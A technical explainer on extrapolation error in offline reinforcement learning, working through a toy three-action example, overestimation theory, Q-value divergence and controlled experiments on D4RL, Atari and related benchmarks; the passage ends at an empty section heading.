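# Extrapolation error on unseen actions in offline reinforcement learning

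## Learning to act from a fixed record of past decisions

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions from a fixed record of earlier decisions by people or machines, such as the treatment histories of a hospital's patients or a million steps of a robot's sensor readings and motor commands. The program cannot experiment, so it has to work out a rule for acting from that record alone, ideally a better rule than the one that produced the record. To do better, it has to estimate how other choices would have turned out. Its estimates for choices that the record does not contain can be far off, which researchers call extrapolation error, and sometimes the error is large enough to ruin the learned rule.

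### States, actions and values

Reinforcement learning, offline or not, models a decision problem as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a robot's joint angles. The decision-maker takes an action a and receives a numerical reward r, and the world moves to a next state s′, which may depend partly on chance. A policy π assigns a probability to each available action in every state. The return is the sum of the rewards until the episode ends, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1. The aim is to find a policy with the highest possible average return.

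The example here is a toy problem with two states, s0 and s1. The only action in s0 gives a reward of 0 and leads to s1. In s1 there are three actions. A gives a reward of 1, B gives 2 and C gives −10, and each ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9.

The central quantity is Q(s, a), the value of an action. For a given policy π, Q^π(s, a) is the average return from taking action a in state s and following π from then on. It obeys the Bellman equation, which Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on the field, write in essentially this form:

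Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ Q^π(s′, a′) ], with a′ drawn from π

In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of π's next action. The E denotes an average over the possible next states and the actions π might pick there. In the toy problem, the episode ends after the action in s1, so A is worth 1 and B is worth 2. If π picks each half the time, the single action in s0 is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35.

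For the best possible policy the equation changes in one place:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ]

The optimal value of an action, Q*, is the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards. In the toy problem, this is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Choosing the action with the highest Q* in each state gives the best policy.

A learning algorithm has neither function at the start, so it begins with a guess and improves it. It computes the right-hand side of the equation with its current guess and moves Q(s, a) toward the result, the Bellman target. This is called bootstrapping because the target depends on the guess. When the algorithm can compute the right-hand side exactly for every state and action, repeating this step converges to the true values.

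### The log and the policy behind it

In offline reinforcement learning, the data are logged transitions (s, a, r, s′), each recording that somebody took action a in state s, received reward r and ended up in state s′. A transition from the toy problem might be (s1, B, 2, end). A transition contains almost everything a Bellman target needs, but it lacks a′, the action to be valued in the next state, so the learning algorithm has to supply it.

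The behavior policy, β, is the rule, person or mixture of rules whose decisions produced the log. Often nobody can write it down; a hospital's policy, for example, is whatever its doctors happened to prescribe. Its support in a given state is the set of actions to which it gives non-zero probability. Suppose the toy log contains A and B equally often and never C, because the behavior policy never picks C. Then the support in s1 is A and B. A finite log can also miss an action inside the support, such as a drug that doctors prescribe once in ten thousand cases. Where actions are continuous, as with motor torques, hardly any exact action occurs twice, so an unseen action is defined more loosely as one that the data do not contain in or near the given state. Researchers call this an "out-of-distribution action".

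Reinforcement learning algorithms differ in where their transitions come from. An on-policy algorithm learns only from transitions its current policy has produced. An off-policy algorithm can also learn from transitions that other policies produced, typically earlier versions of its own, but it usually keeps collecting new ones. An offline algorithm learns from one fixed log and gets no new data until training is over. Older papers call this "batch reinforcement learning". Levine and colleagues point out that one can in principle turn any off-policy algorithm into an offline one by filling its memory with the log and removing the step that collects data, though the result does not always work.

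Researchers accept this handicap because trial and error can be "expensive, slow, or unsafe" (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026, *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*). Medicine is the clearest case. Levine and colleagues rule out treating patients with a half-trained policy, but records of physicians' decisions and what happened next already exist. *Offline Learning for Planning* (Angelotti, Drougard and Chanel, 2020) adds drones, self-driving cars and robots that work alongside people. A chemical plant operator would likewise have years of control-room logs and not want a program to try random valve settings. For robots, part of the reason is that old data can be reused. Levine and colleagues imagine a kitchen robot that learns to make a soup with onions and carrots from its logs of making one soup with onions and another with carrots.

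Imitation learning, or behavioral cloning, skips values and trains a network to copy the logged actions. It competes well with offline reinforcement learning when the log comes from an expert, but the appeal of the offline approach is that it can do better than copying. In the toy problem, copying the log earns 1.5 on average in s1, while a learner that works out the values picks B every time and earns 2, using only actions in the log.

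### Two networks: a critic and an actor

With three actions, finding the best one takes three look-ups. With a robot arm, where an action is a list of continuous torques, searching for the maximum at every step is costly, and most of the methods in this field split the work between two neural networks. The critic takes a state and an action and returns an estimate of Q(s, a). The actor is the policy itself. Training alternates between them, roughly as follows in Levine and colleagues' generic version:

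1. Draw a batch of transitions from the log. For each one, sample an action a′ from the actor in state s′, compute the target r + γ · Q(s′, a′), and adjust the critic to shrink the squared gap between Q(s, a) and the target.
2. Take states from the log, sample actions for them from the actor, and adjust the actor so that it more often produces the actions that the critic rates highly.

In Levine and colleagues' pseudocode, a comment beside the second step reads "do not use actions in the buffer!", where the buffer is the stored data. The logged action is therefore used only as the a in the Q(s, a) being updated. Everywhere else, the critic must evaluate actions that the actor produces.

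A neural network returns a number for any input, including inputs unlike its training data, and nothing in the output shows when the number is a guess. Levine and colleagues note that standard training gives no guarantee about the size of the error on such inputs.

### How far one policy is from another

Many of the methods in this field measure how far the learned policy has drifted from the behavior policy. Angelotti and colleagues list several candidate distances; the one that recurs most is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

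KL(π‖β) = sum over actions a of π(a) · ln( π(a) / β(a) )

The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of an action's probability under the first policy to its probability under the second, with actions drawn from the first policy. It is 0 when the two policies are identical.

At s1 in the toy problem, β picks A and B half the time each. If the learned policy π picks B 90% of the time and A 10%, then KL(π‖β) = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37. KL(β‖π) is about 0.51, so the order of the two policies matters.

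The direction of the KL divergence matters much more when π can choose C. If π gives C a probability of 1%, KL(π‖β) is infinite because its sum contains ln(0.01/0). If π splits the remaining 99% evenly between A and B, KL(β‖π) is about 0.01, because it averages only over the actions β takes, and β never takes C. A penalty on KL(π‖β) therefore prevents π from leaving β's support, while a penalty on KL(β‖π) barely discourages it.

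### D4RL, OGBench and the normalized score

Most of the experimental evidence on these methods comes from D4RL, a collection of datasets and simulated tasks that Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) released as a common benchmark. They chose simulators because a new policy takes actions that the log does not contain, so the log alone cannot reliably show how good the policy is, and somebody has to run it. Anyone can do that in a simulator, but the resulting scores come from a kind of test that a hospital could not carry out.

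According to *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), the most widely used part is a set of twelve locomotion datasets. They combine three simulated bodies (the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, and HalfCheetah) with four grades of data. The "random" data come from an untrained policy. For "medium", Fu and colleagues trained an agent with an actor-critic algorithm, stopped when it reached about a third of the expert's performance, and recorded a million steps of its behavior. "Medium-replay" contains everything the agent experienced while training to that level, and "medium-expert" mixes equal amounts of medium and expert data.

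The maze tasks instead test whether a learner can combine routes it has seen, which Fu and colleagues call stitching. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot must reach a goal, and the reward is 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise. Much of the data shows the robot walking between other places, so a learner that has seen routes from X to Y and from Y to Z has to join them to get from X to Z. D4RL also has kitchen and driving tasks, and tasks for a simulated hand (turning a pen, opening a door, hammering a nail, moving a ball), some with only 25 human demonstrations.

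To compare results across tasks, Fu and colleagues rescale every return:

normalized score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

Scores are normalized so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) lists the two reference returns for Hopper as −20.27 and 3234.3, so a policy with a return of 1,500 scores 100 × 1520.27 / 3254.57, or about 47. Scores can fall below 0 or exceed 100. For the locomotion tasks the expert is a fully trained agent, while for AntMaze a score of 100 represents an estimate of the best attainable score.

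A normalized score means little without its reference returns, and those have begun to vary. D4RL depends on old simulation software that nobody maintains. *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026) regenerates the data for D4RL's main tasks on current software, as part of a library of 338 datasets. The new data are not identical to the old, and plain imitation does better on the new AntMaze data than on the original. Minari also has a separate locomotion collection with stronger experts, whose returns are 1.34 times those of D4RL's expert on HalfCheetah and 1.49 times on Walker2d, so a score of 100 there requires a higher return. Omi and colleagues, who trained more than 160,000 policies on Minari data, replace the expert's return with the average return of the dataset itself, so a policy that only matches the average return of medium data gets a full score.

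D4RL's locomotion scores also no longer separate strong methods well. *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026) describes the standard D4RL tasks as saturated since 2024, meaning that good methods all score about as high as the tasks allow, but this does not hold for the whole suite. When Younis and colleagues ran six established algorithms on the regenerated data, none scored above 27.6 on the door, hammer and ball-moving tasks with human or partly human data. Several newer collections have joined D4RL, including V-D4RL, which uses camera images in place of exact measurements, and D5RL, which has more realistic robot tasks.

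*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) is the most important benchmark for recent work. Its 85 datasets cover eight types of environment, including a robot arm that solves button puzzles and mazes for a simulated humanoid, where the longest task takes about 3,000 steps, compared with roughly 400 in D4RL's AntMaze. Some of the maze datasets contain only short fragments, and a learner has to stitch together up to eight of them. OGBench is designed for goal-reaching. The policy receives a target state, and its score is the percentage of attempts that reach it. For ordinary offline reinforcement learning, Park and colleagues fix one goal and relabel the data with rewards for reaching it. With five goals per environment, that makes 410 reward-based tasks. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls D4RL the standard suite for continuous control, and some papers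 on newer methods report results on both, with OGBench as the main test and D4RL for comparison with older work.

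## How a learned value function overrates actions it has never seen

The next action a′ in a Bellman target comes from the actor, so the dataset may contain no similar action in state s′. The critic's value for a′ is then a guess, but training uses it as if it were a measured reward. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) attributes the resulting extrapolation error to a mismatch between the data and the states and actions the current policy visits.

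### The three-action example

Suppose the three actions in s1 of the toy problem are doses of a drug: one unit for A, two for B and five for C, which never appears in the log. Suppose the critic in s1 is a straight line fitted to the log. The line passes exactly through both logged results and predicts 5 for a dose of five units. That is a reasonable guess, but C actually yields −10, so the prediction is 15 too high.

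| Action | True value | In the log? | Critic's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in s1 | 1 | yes | 1 |
| B in s1 | 2 | yes | 2 |
| C in s1 | −10 | never | 5 |
| The only action in s0 | 1.8 at best | yes | 4.5 |

The last row follows from the third because the target for s0 is 0.9 times the highest value in s1, or 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. A policy that follows the critic picks C and earns 0.9 × (−10) = −9 from s0, compared with 1.8 for picking B and 1.35 for copying the log.

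The overestimate does not show up during training. The critic matches every logged reward, and its value for s0 equals its target, so the training loss is zero.

The error is harmful here because it is an overestimate. If the critic had rated C at −3, it would still have been wrong by 7, but B would have had the highest value, and both the target and the policy would have been correct. If an underrated unseen action is good, the learner never finds it, but the learner can still choose the best action in the data.

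The inflated value also spreads to earlier states. Suppose a new state z comes before s0 and has two logged actions: one ends the episode with a reward of 3, and the other gives no reward and leads to s0. The true value of going on to s0 is at most 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62, so ending the episode is better. But the critic values going on at 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05, so the policy continues through s0 to s1 and picks C, for a return of −8.1. The policy chooses wrongly in z because the critic overestimates C, two steps later, even though the log contains both of z's actions with their correct outcomes.

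An overestimate would do no harm if it raised all values equally, since the ranking of actions would stay the same. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* that overestimates in practice differ between states and actions, and that bootstrapping then spreads wrong information about which states are better. Discounting shrinks the inflated value as it passes back to earlier states, but it shrinks the true value by the same factor. Ten steps before s0, the critic's value is 1.57 and the true one is 0.63, so the estimate is still about 2.5 times the true value.

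### Where the errors come from

Fujimoto and colleagues trace extrapolation error to absent data, model bias and training mismatch.

The estimated value of a state-action pair (s′, a′) can be arbitrarily bad when there is too little data near it. Fujimoto and colleagues show that this can happen even without neural networks, using a problem with two states, left and right, and two actions, X and Y. Taking X in the left state gives a reward of 1 and leads to the right state. Taking Y in the right state gives no reward and leads back to the left state. The log contains only these two transitions, which are the best possible behavior. The researchers apply kernel-based reinforcement learning, an older method that values an action by averaging over logged examples of that action, with more weight on examples from similar states. Because the log has only one example of each action, the value of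 that example carries over to both states. At a discount factor of 0.9, X gets a value of 5.26 and Y gets 4.74 in both states, so the learned policy picks X in the right state too, where it gives no reward. The method uses only logged actions in its targets, and both values are correct for the states they came from. The error arises only when the policy compares a logged action with an unseen one.

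Model bias arises because the log contains only the outcomes that happened to occur. When outcomes are random, the target should average over all possible next states, weighted by their true probabilities. If a treatment cures nine patients in ten, but the log contains only two patients who received it and both recovered, the learned value will be as high as if the treatment always worked. Further training on the same log cannot correct this error, which can affect even a policy that takes only logged actions.

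Training mismatch can arise even when the log contains enough data on every action. The critic trains on transitions in proportion to how often they appear, so it fits the common ones best. Suppose that in some state 99% of the logged actions are A and 1% are B. An error of 1 in the value of B then adds about as much to the squared loss as an error of 0.1 in the value of A. If the learned policy always picks B in that state, its estimated value there is the critic's value for B, which had little weight in training.

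One possible repair is to reweight the loss so that each transition counts according to how often the new policy would take that action. This can help with B in the last example but not with C, because the log has no examples of C to reweight. Fujimoto and colleagues make this point, and Kim and Lee (2026) repeat it for current methods in *Frictional Q-Learning*.

### Why unbiased errors turn into overestimates

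A value function can underestimate an action missing from the data as easily as overestimate it. The upward bias comes from picking the highest estimate, as Thrun and Schwartz explained in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* (1993).

Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and the estimate for each has an independent random error from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the largest of the ten averages about 1.54, and the Bellman target uses the largest. This average maximum rises with the number of actions, from 0.56 with two to about 2.5 with a hundred, because more actions give more chances for a large overestimate.

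Thrun and Schwartz did the calculation for errors spread evenly between −ε and ε. With n actions of equal true value, the average overestimate in the target is

γ · ε · (n − 1) / (n + 1)

For ten actions, ε = 1 and γ = 0.9, this comes to about 0.74. The average overestimate is largest when all actions have the same true value. It is zero when one action is so much better than the rest that its range of possible estimates does not overlap with theirs. Thrun and Schwartz expected it to be close to zero in games, where few moves are good, and close to its maximum in navigation, where many small movements are about equally useful. Robot control with continuous torques seems closer to navigation in this respect.

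Their calculation assumes independent errors, but the effect does not require them. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that if m actions have equal true values, and the errors in their estimates sum to zero with a mean square of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C / (m − 1)). For ten actions and C = 1, this minimum is 1/3, which occurs when nine actions are overrated by 1/3 each and the tenth is underrated by 3.

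Overestimation can also occur without noise. In another demonstration, van Hasselt and colleagues gave ten actions the same true value as each other in every state and fitted a separate polynomial to each action, using exact values at a handful of states. Each action was missing a different pair of states. The highest of the ten estimates was above the true value in almost every state. A more flexible polynomial, which could pass through every data point, made the overestimates worse because it swung more widely between the points. A critic that fits its data perfectly can therefore be less accurate where it has no data than one that fits less closely.

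Offline learning adds a further problem because the errors are larger for some actions than for others. Suppose again that ten actions are all worth 0, but two are in the log and eight are not. Let the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 for the logged actions and 1 for the unseen ones. The highest estimate belongs to an unseen action more than 99 times in 100, and it averages about 1.4. Maximization therefore both inflates the target and steers the learner toward the actions about which the log has the least information.

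An actor network has much the same effect without computing a maximum, because in a continuous action space, training can move its output to any action where the critic happens to have a peak.

These overestimates can also accumulate along a path. Thrun and Schwartz consider a task with a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and nothing before that. The correct values rise toward the goal, so a learner finds its way by moving to higher values. Suppose that the discount factor γ is 0.9 and every update overrates the next value by c = 0.2. The last action before the goal has a value of 1, but the action before that gets 0.9 × (1 + 0.2) = 1.08, so it looks better than the final step. They show that under such constant overestimation, one should expect learning to fail whenever γ is greater than 1/(1 + c), which is 0.83 here.

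A longer path leaves less room for error. For 60 steps and five actions, a calculation under deliberately unfavorable assumptions requires ε to stay below about 0.009, on a scale where the goal is worth 1. Still, in the simulated robot task, one type of network often learned values that were too high by 10 or more, although no return could exceed 1.

### The error in exact terms

When there are few states and actions, the critic can be a table with one entry per state-action pair, and extrapolation error has an exact formula. Fujimoto and colleagues first show that Q-learning trained on a log converges to the optimal values of a different decision problem, M_B, which they construct from the log. In M_B, the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a is the share of logged cases of a in s that led to s′. For a pair missing from the log, M_B ends the episode and gives a reward equal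 to the pair's initial table entry, which Q-learning never updates.

For a policy π, they define the tabular extrapolation error as the true value minus the value learned from the log:

ε(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − Q_B^π(s, a)

An overestimate therefore gives a negative ε. Writing out both values with the Bellman equation and rearranging gives a recursion:

ε(s, a) = Σ over s′ of [ p(s′|s, a) − p_B(s′|s, a) ] · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ · Σ over a′ of π(a′|s′) · Q_B^π(s′, a′) ]
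 + γ · Σ over s′ of p(s′|s, a) · Σ over a′ of π(a′|s′) · ε(s′, a′)

Here p is the true probability of reaching s′ and p_B is the probability in the log. The first line is the error that arises at this step, which is the difference between the true and logged probabilities, weighted by how much each outcome appears to be worth. If the logged probabilities are correct, this line is zero. The second line is the error inherited from later steps, which is the average error of the actions π will take next, discounted by γ. The equation has the same form as the Bellman equation, with errors in place of values.

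In the three-action example, let π be the policy that picks C, and let the table's entry for C start at 5. C always ends the episode, with a reward of −10 in reality and 5 in M_B. The first line gives −10 − 5 = −15, and there is no later step, so ε(s1, C) = −15. The log is accurate for s0, so the first line is zero there. The second line gives 0.9 × (−15) = −13.5, which is the −9 that the policy earns minus the 4.5 that the critic predicted.

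*Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) uses a similar recursion but measures the learned value against the best possible policy. For s0 that error is 1.8 − 4.5 = −2.7. All of it comes from the term that compares the two policies' actions, which is 0.9 times the difference between the critic's value for B, the best policy's choice, and its value for C. The −2.7 is the inflation in the target, while the −13.5 is how far the return falls short of the learned value when the policy is run.

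Fujimoto and colleagues measure a policy's extrapolation error by averaging the size of ε over the states and actions that the policy visits. A policy that picks B therefore has no extrapolation error, even though the table still holds a 5 for C. Fujimoto and colleagues also prove that a policy's error is zero for every possible reward function if and only if the logged transition probabilities match the true ones at each state-action pair it visits. If transitions are deterministic, one logged example of each pair is enough, and this result is the basis for their remedy of restricting the policy to actions in the log. Matching the probabilities exactly may take infinitely many examples if transitions are random.

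The recursion also shows why long tasks are harder. If every step adds a new error of 0.1, the total approaches 0.1 / (1 − γ), which is 1 for a discount factor γ of 0.9 and 10 for 0.99. Kim and Lee note that theoretical bounds on extrapolation error grow faster, in proportion to 1 / (1 − γ)², so raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 loosens the bound a hundredfold. The actual error may be far below this worst-case bound.

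### When the error feeds itself

In a tabular value function, a wrong value for an unseen state-action pair stays the same during training. A neural network uses the same weights for all pairs, so each update on a logged pair also shifts the values of unseen ones. If the target for that update depends on an unseen pair's value, the target moves too, and it can move away faster than the prediction approaches it.

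A critic with a single weight w can show how this error grows. It assigns a value of w to a logged state-action pair x and 2w to the unseen pair x* that supplies the target. All rewards are 0, so every true value is 0 and the correct weight is 0. If w starts at 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the prediction for x is 1 and the target is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, a gap of 0.8. If each training step raises w by a tenth of the gap, the first step brings w to 1.08, the target to 1.944 and the gap to 0.864. The gap keeps growing by 8% per step and reaches about 1,760 after a hundred steps.

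Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, call this self-excitation and give a condition for it. For one logged pair x and its target pair x*, the values run away if

γ · G(x*, x) > G(x, x)

G(x*, x) measures how much a small training step on x changes the critic's value at x*, and G(x, x) measures how much the same step changes the value at x. G is the inner product of the network's gradients at the two inputs, known as the neural tangent kernel. In the one-weight critic, G(x, x) is 1 and G(x*, x) is 2. The condition holds because 1.8 is greater than 1.

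A real log has many pairs that influence each other, and the condition becomes one about a matrix:

A = γ · G(X*, X) − G(X, X)

X stands for all the logged pairs and X* for the next-state pairs in their targets. The errors grow without limit if and only if A has an eigenvalue with a positive real part, because each eigenvalue gives the rate at which one pattern of errors across the log grows or shrinks during training.

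It matters that x* is unseen. If the one-weight critic's log also contained x*, with its true outcome of 0, training on that pair would reduce w by 0.4w per step, while training on x increases it by only 0.08w, so the weight would shrink toward its correct value. Yue and colleagues make the related observation that when a log consists of complete episodes, the next state's value also gets its own updates, which helps to limit divergence.

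The proof assumes that training steps are tiny, nothing constrains the policy, and the targets come from the current critic. It also assumes that the policy's preferred actions and the direction of the kernel have stopped changing. Yue and colleagues observed this in their D4RL runs, but they say the reason is still unknown.

Within those limits, the theory predicted well. When they raised the discount factor, the largest eigenvalue became positive, and those were the runs in which the critic's values passed a million. For a two-layer network trained with plain gradient descent, the theory predicts that values reach infinity at a specific step. A line fitted to steps 450 to 500 of one run put that point at step 605, and the network did break down there. Most practical algorithms differ from this setup by computing targets from a slowly updated copy of the critic. The copy delays the feedback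 but doesn't guarantee stability. The agents that Fujimoto and colleagues trained on fixed logs used one, and their value estimates still diverged.

Yue and colleagues also investigated why G(x*, x) should be large for an action far from the data. They took a wide two-layer network and plotted how strongly a change at one point, (0.1, 0.2), affects the value at others. The change moved the value at (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much as the value at the point itself, although one would expect the influence to fade with distance. Far from the data, such a network becomes a linear function, so a small change in slope changes the value most at distant points. This also fits their diverging runs, in which the policy's preferred actions drifted to the edge of the allowed range.

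When they added layer normalization, a standard component that rescales the signals inside a network, the influence peaked at the original point and faded with distance. In their test on Walker2d data, the eigenvalue then stayed low and the values stable, without any constraint on the policy. Stable values can still be wrong, however. In the three-action example, the critic's value for C stays at 5, and the policy still earns −9.

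### Why trying the action corrects the error

An online learner can make the same mistake about C, but it then tries C and receives −10. Over a few bad episodes, the critic's value for C drops, B becomes the highest-rated action in s1, and the target for s0 returns to 1.8. Fujimoto and colleagues note that overestimates can be useful online, because they lead the learner to try actions it knows little about. Many online algorithms explore this way on purpose, an approach called "optimism in the face of uncertainty".

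New data do not remove every overestimate. Van Hasselt and colleagues studied DQN, an algorithm that learned to play Atari games by trial and error, and found that its values were far too high in some games even though it kept collecting experience. In two extreme cases, its scores fell when the overestimates began. Their remedy, Double Q-learning, keeps two sets of values and uses one to select the next action and the other to estimate that action's value. A chance overestimate in one set is unlikely to recur in the other if their errors are independent. For C, the errors may well not be independent. If two value functions both fit a straight line through A and B, both give C a value of 5, so comparing them does not reveal an error.

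An offline learner never receives the transition (s1, C, −10, end), so, as Zhang and colleagues put it, no new reward arrives to correct the estimate. Longer training only spreads the 4.5 to more states. A larger log from the same behavior policy does not help either, because that policy never picks C, and a million more records of A and B would be equally consistent with a reward of 5 or −10 for C.

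## Which data make the failure appear: the controlled experiments

The log in the three-action example leaves out C by design. Real logs usually contain some bad decisions as well as good ones, and how much the missing actions hurt a learner's performance depends on what else is in the log. Several research groups have tested this by changing the data while keeping the algorithm the same, and their early results seemed contradictory.

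### One simulated robot, three logs

Fujimoto and colleagues used Hopper, a one-legged robot whose policy sets three motor torques at every step. They trained it with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a 2015 actor-critic algorithm that does nothing to keep the policy near its data. In each experiment, one DDPG agent acted in the simulator and filled a buffer with a million transitions. A second DDPG agent, with freshly initialized networks, learned from that buffer without adding to it. To check the second agent's critic, the researchers ran its current policy from each of 100 state-action pairs in the buffer to the end of the episode and compared the returns with the critic's estimates.

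The experiments used three kinds of buffer. The "final buffer" held everything one agent experienced during its training, with heavy random noise (standard deviation 0.5, for torques between −1 and 1) added to its actions so that it would try many of them. The "imitation" buffer came from an expert agent that had already finished training. In the "concurrent" experiment, a second agent trained alongside the first, and both learned from the same buffer as the first agent filled it.

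In all three experiments, the second agent did markedly worse than the agent that collected the data. With the final buffer, its value estimates were highly unstable and its returns suffered, even though the noise was meant to vary the data. With expert data, it failed to learn at all. Its critic overestimated the value of actions the expert never took, so the agent soon moved to those actions and the estimates diverged. Expert data are especially uninformative about the effects of bad actions because they contain hardly any.

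In the concurrent experiment, the second agent fell far behind the first in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the first agent's stayed stable. This was surprising because both agents used the same algorithm and learned from the same transitions. Since the first agent learned well, too little data, bad data, or a weak algorithm could not explain the second agent's failure. The agents started with different weights, and only the first chose the actions. The first agent corrected its overestimates by trying the actions it overrated, but the second agent overrated different actions, which the first never tried.

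### Two agents on one stream of data

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied the concurrent design to Atari games to find out which part of learning causes the failure. They based their experiments on a 1963 psychology study by Held and Hein, in which two young animals received the same visual input, but only the one that controlled the movements producing it developed adequate vision.

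In the "tandem" version, an active Double DQN agent (DQN with Double Q-learning) plays the game, and a passive one trains on the same batches of the active agent's transitions in the same order. An Atari game has at most 18 joystick actions, so the network can estimate the value of each one and needs no separate actor. Across 57 games, the passive agent generally failed to learn from data that were sufficient for the active one. After 100 million steps, the two agents' highest-valued actions differed in more than 75% of states on average. In about 12 of the games, the passive agent also strongly overestimated the values of some actions, and the overestimation grew with training.

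Ostrovski and colleagues tested the role of bootstrapping by giving the passive agent the active agent's Bellman targets, so that both networks trained on identical inputs and targets. The passive agent no longer overestimated values relative to the active agent, but the gap in scores narrowed only a little. The passive agent still failed to learn effectively except in the easiest games, such as Pong.

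In the three-action example, correct targets can fail to help. Suppose the target for s0 comes from an agent that has tried C, so it has the correct value, 1.8. The learner's own log still lacks C, so its critic assigns C a value of 5 in s1, and the learner picks C and receives −9.

A harsher variant, the "forked tandem", also removes the difference in starting weights. The researchers trained an agent partway, froze it and made a copy. The frozen original kept playing, and the copy kept training on the original's data. The copy therefore began as a good player learning from its own policy's behavior, yet its scores fell rapidly in all but the easiest games. They also fell when the researchers replaced Q-learning with regression on the returns that followed each logged action, which involves neither bootstrapping nor a maximum. The network learned to predict those returns well, but it made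 errors, including some overestimates, in the values of actions the frozen policy rarely took.

Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that bootstrapping amplifies the failure but does not cause it. Diverging values are therefore only the extreme case, because an error much too small to make a critic diverge can still change which action has the highest value.

Changing the data had a larger effect. The active agent takes a random action with a small probability ε, and raising ε brought the passive agent's score closer to the active agent's. Randomness in the game itself, which sometimes repeated the previous action regardless of the agent's choice, made no substantial difference. In the forked version, the copy's performance declined more slowly when it trained on a fixed buffer of a million transitions from many successive versions of the policy than when it trained on an endless stream from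 the single frozen version. Training the passive agent partly on its own play had the clearest effect. The gap shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of its data came from its own play, and disappeared when half did.

The network also matters. When the passive agent took the first four of its five layers from the active agent and trained only the last, it played about as well as the active agent. When it learned to reproduce the active network's values for every action, including the unlogged ones, the gap shrank greatly and closed in some games, so the network could represent a much better policy than the one it learned from the log. Extra updates on the same data made the passive agent worse, so undertraining did not explain the gap either. The evidence on network size is unclear because Ostrovski and colleagues report in their main text that wider networks narrowed the gap and deeper ones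 widened it, but report the opposite in the appendix.

### Standard algorithms that learned well from a log

Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019), in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, got much better results from a much larger log. They trained DQN agents on 60 Atari games for 200 million frames each and kept every transition. An agent chooses an action every four frames, so each run produced about 50 million transitions, from the start of training to the final policy. They then trained several algorithms on these logs alone, without constraining the policy to stay near the data.

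In the table, a score of 0 matches random play and 100 matches the fully trained DQN agent from the online runs. QR-DQN predicts the distribution of returns for each action, while DQN predicts only the average. REM, which Agarwal and colleagues introduced, trains many value estimates together by fitting randomly weighted averages of them. All four ran for five times as many updates as the online agent.

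| Algorithm, trained offline | Median score over 60 games | Games in which it beat online DQN |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, original optimizer | 83.4 | 17 |
| DQN, Adam optimizer | 111.9 | 41 |
| QR-DQN | 118.9 | 45 |
| REM | 123.8 | 49 |

The result is a success for unconstrained learning, because three of the four algorithms typically did better than the best policy in their data. But it contradicts the tandem experiments less than it seems to. The first row compares the same algorithm and optimizer online and offline, and there the offline agent fell short. With the same number of updates as the online agent, its median was only 74.4. Adam, a newer method for adjusting a network's weights, improved the offline score a great deal, but Ostrovski and colleagues found that Adam helped both of their agents and left the gap between them about as large.

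The scores are also each agent's best during training. Agarwal and colleagues note that performance began to deteriorate after a certain number of updates, so they ran the policy in the game and stopped early, which someone with only a log cannot do. Ostrovski and colleagues gave their passive agent a larger buffer to test whether data size explained the difference. This mostly slowed the decline and did not prevent it, which is consistent with a good peak score followed by a fall.

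Agarwal and colleagues tested how much data this success needed by training on random subsets of the logged episodes in five games. With 10% of the episodes, about 5 million transitions, QR-DQN and REM still performed comparably to online DQN in most of the five games. With 1%, about 500,000 transitions, performance dropped drastically. The quality of the data mattered less than the amount. When trained on only the first 20 million frames of each run, collected while the DQN agent was still weak, the two algorithms beat the best policy in the log on most games.

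The same researchers reran the final-buffer experiment on three simulated bodies. DDPG again did poorly. TD3, a successor to DDPG that trains two critics and uses the lower estimate in its targets, did much better than the average logged episode. It did about as well as BCQ, which Fujimoto and colleagues had designed for fixed logs. The average logged episode is easy to beat because it includes early training and the heavy noise. Still, the rerun suggests that the final-buffer failure was due as much to DDPG as to the data. The rerun did not include TD3 on the concurrent or expert data.

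In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (2022), Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues collected data for variety. They ran nine exploration methods in simulated control tasks without task rewards. One method acted at random, and the others sought out, for example, unfamiliar states or transitions that a predictive model got wrong. Each method produced a million transitions, which the researchers then labeled with rewards for whatever task they wanted to teach. On these data, plain TD3 usually beat three algorithms built for offline learning, including TD3+BC, which adds a penalty for departing from the logged actions. From a single log, TD3 came close to solving both standing and walking for a simulated two-legged body. Running was harder, and on HalfCheetah running, none of the results were competitive with the best known policy.

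The ranking reversed when Yarats and colleagues used the training history of an agent pursuing one task. TD3+BC was the strongest method on that task, but plain TD3 matched it once they mixed in a relatively small share of exploratory data. On other tasks, TD3 did nearly as well with 25% exploratory data as with 100%.

### Coverage, number of actions and amount of data

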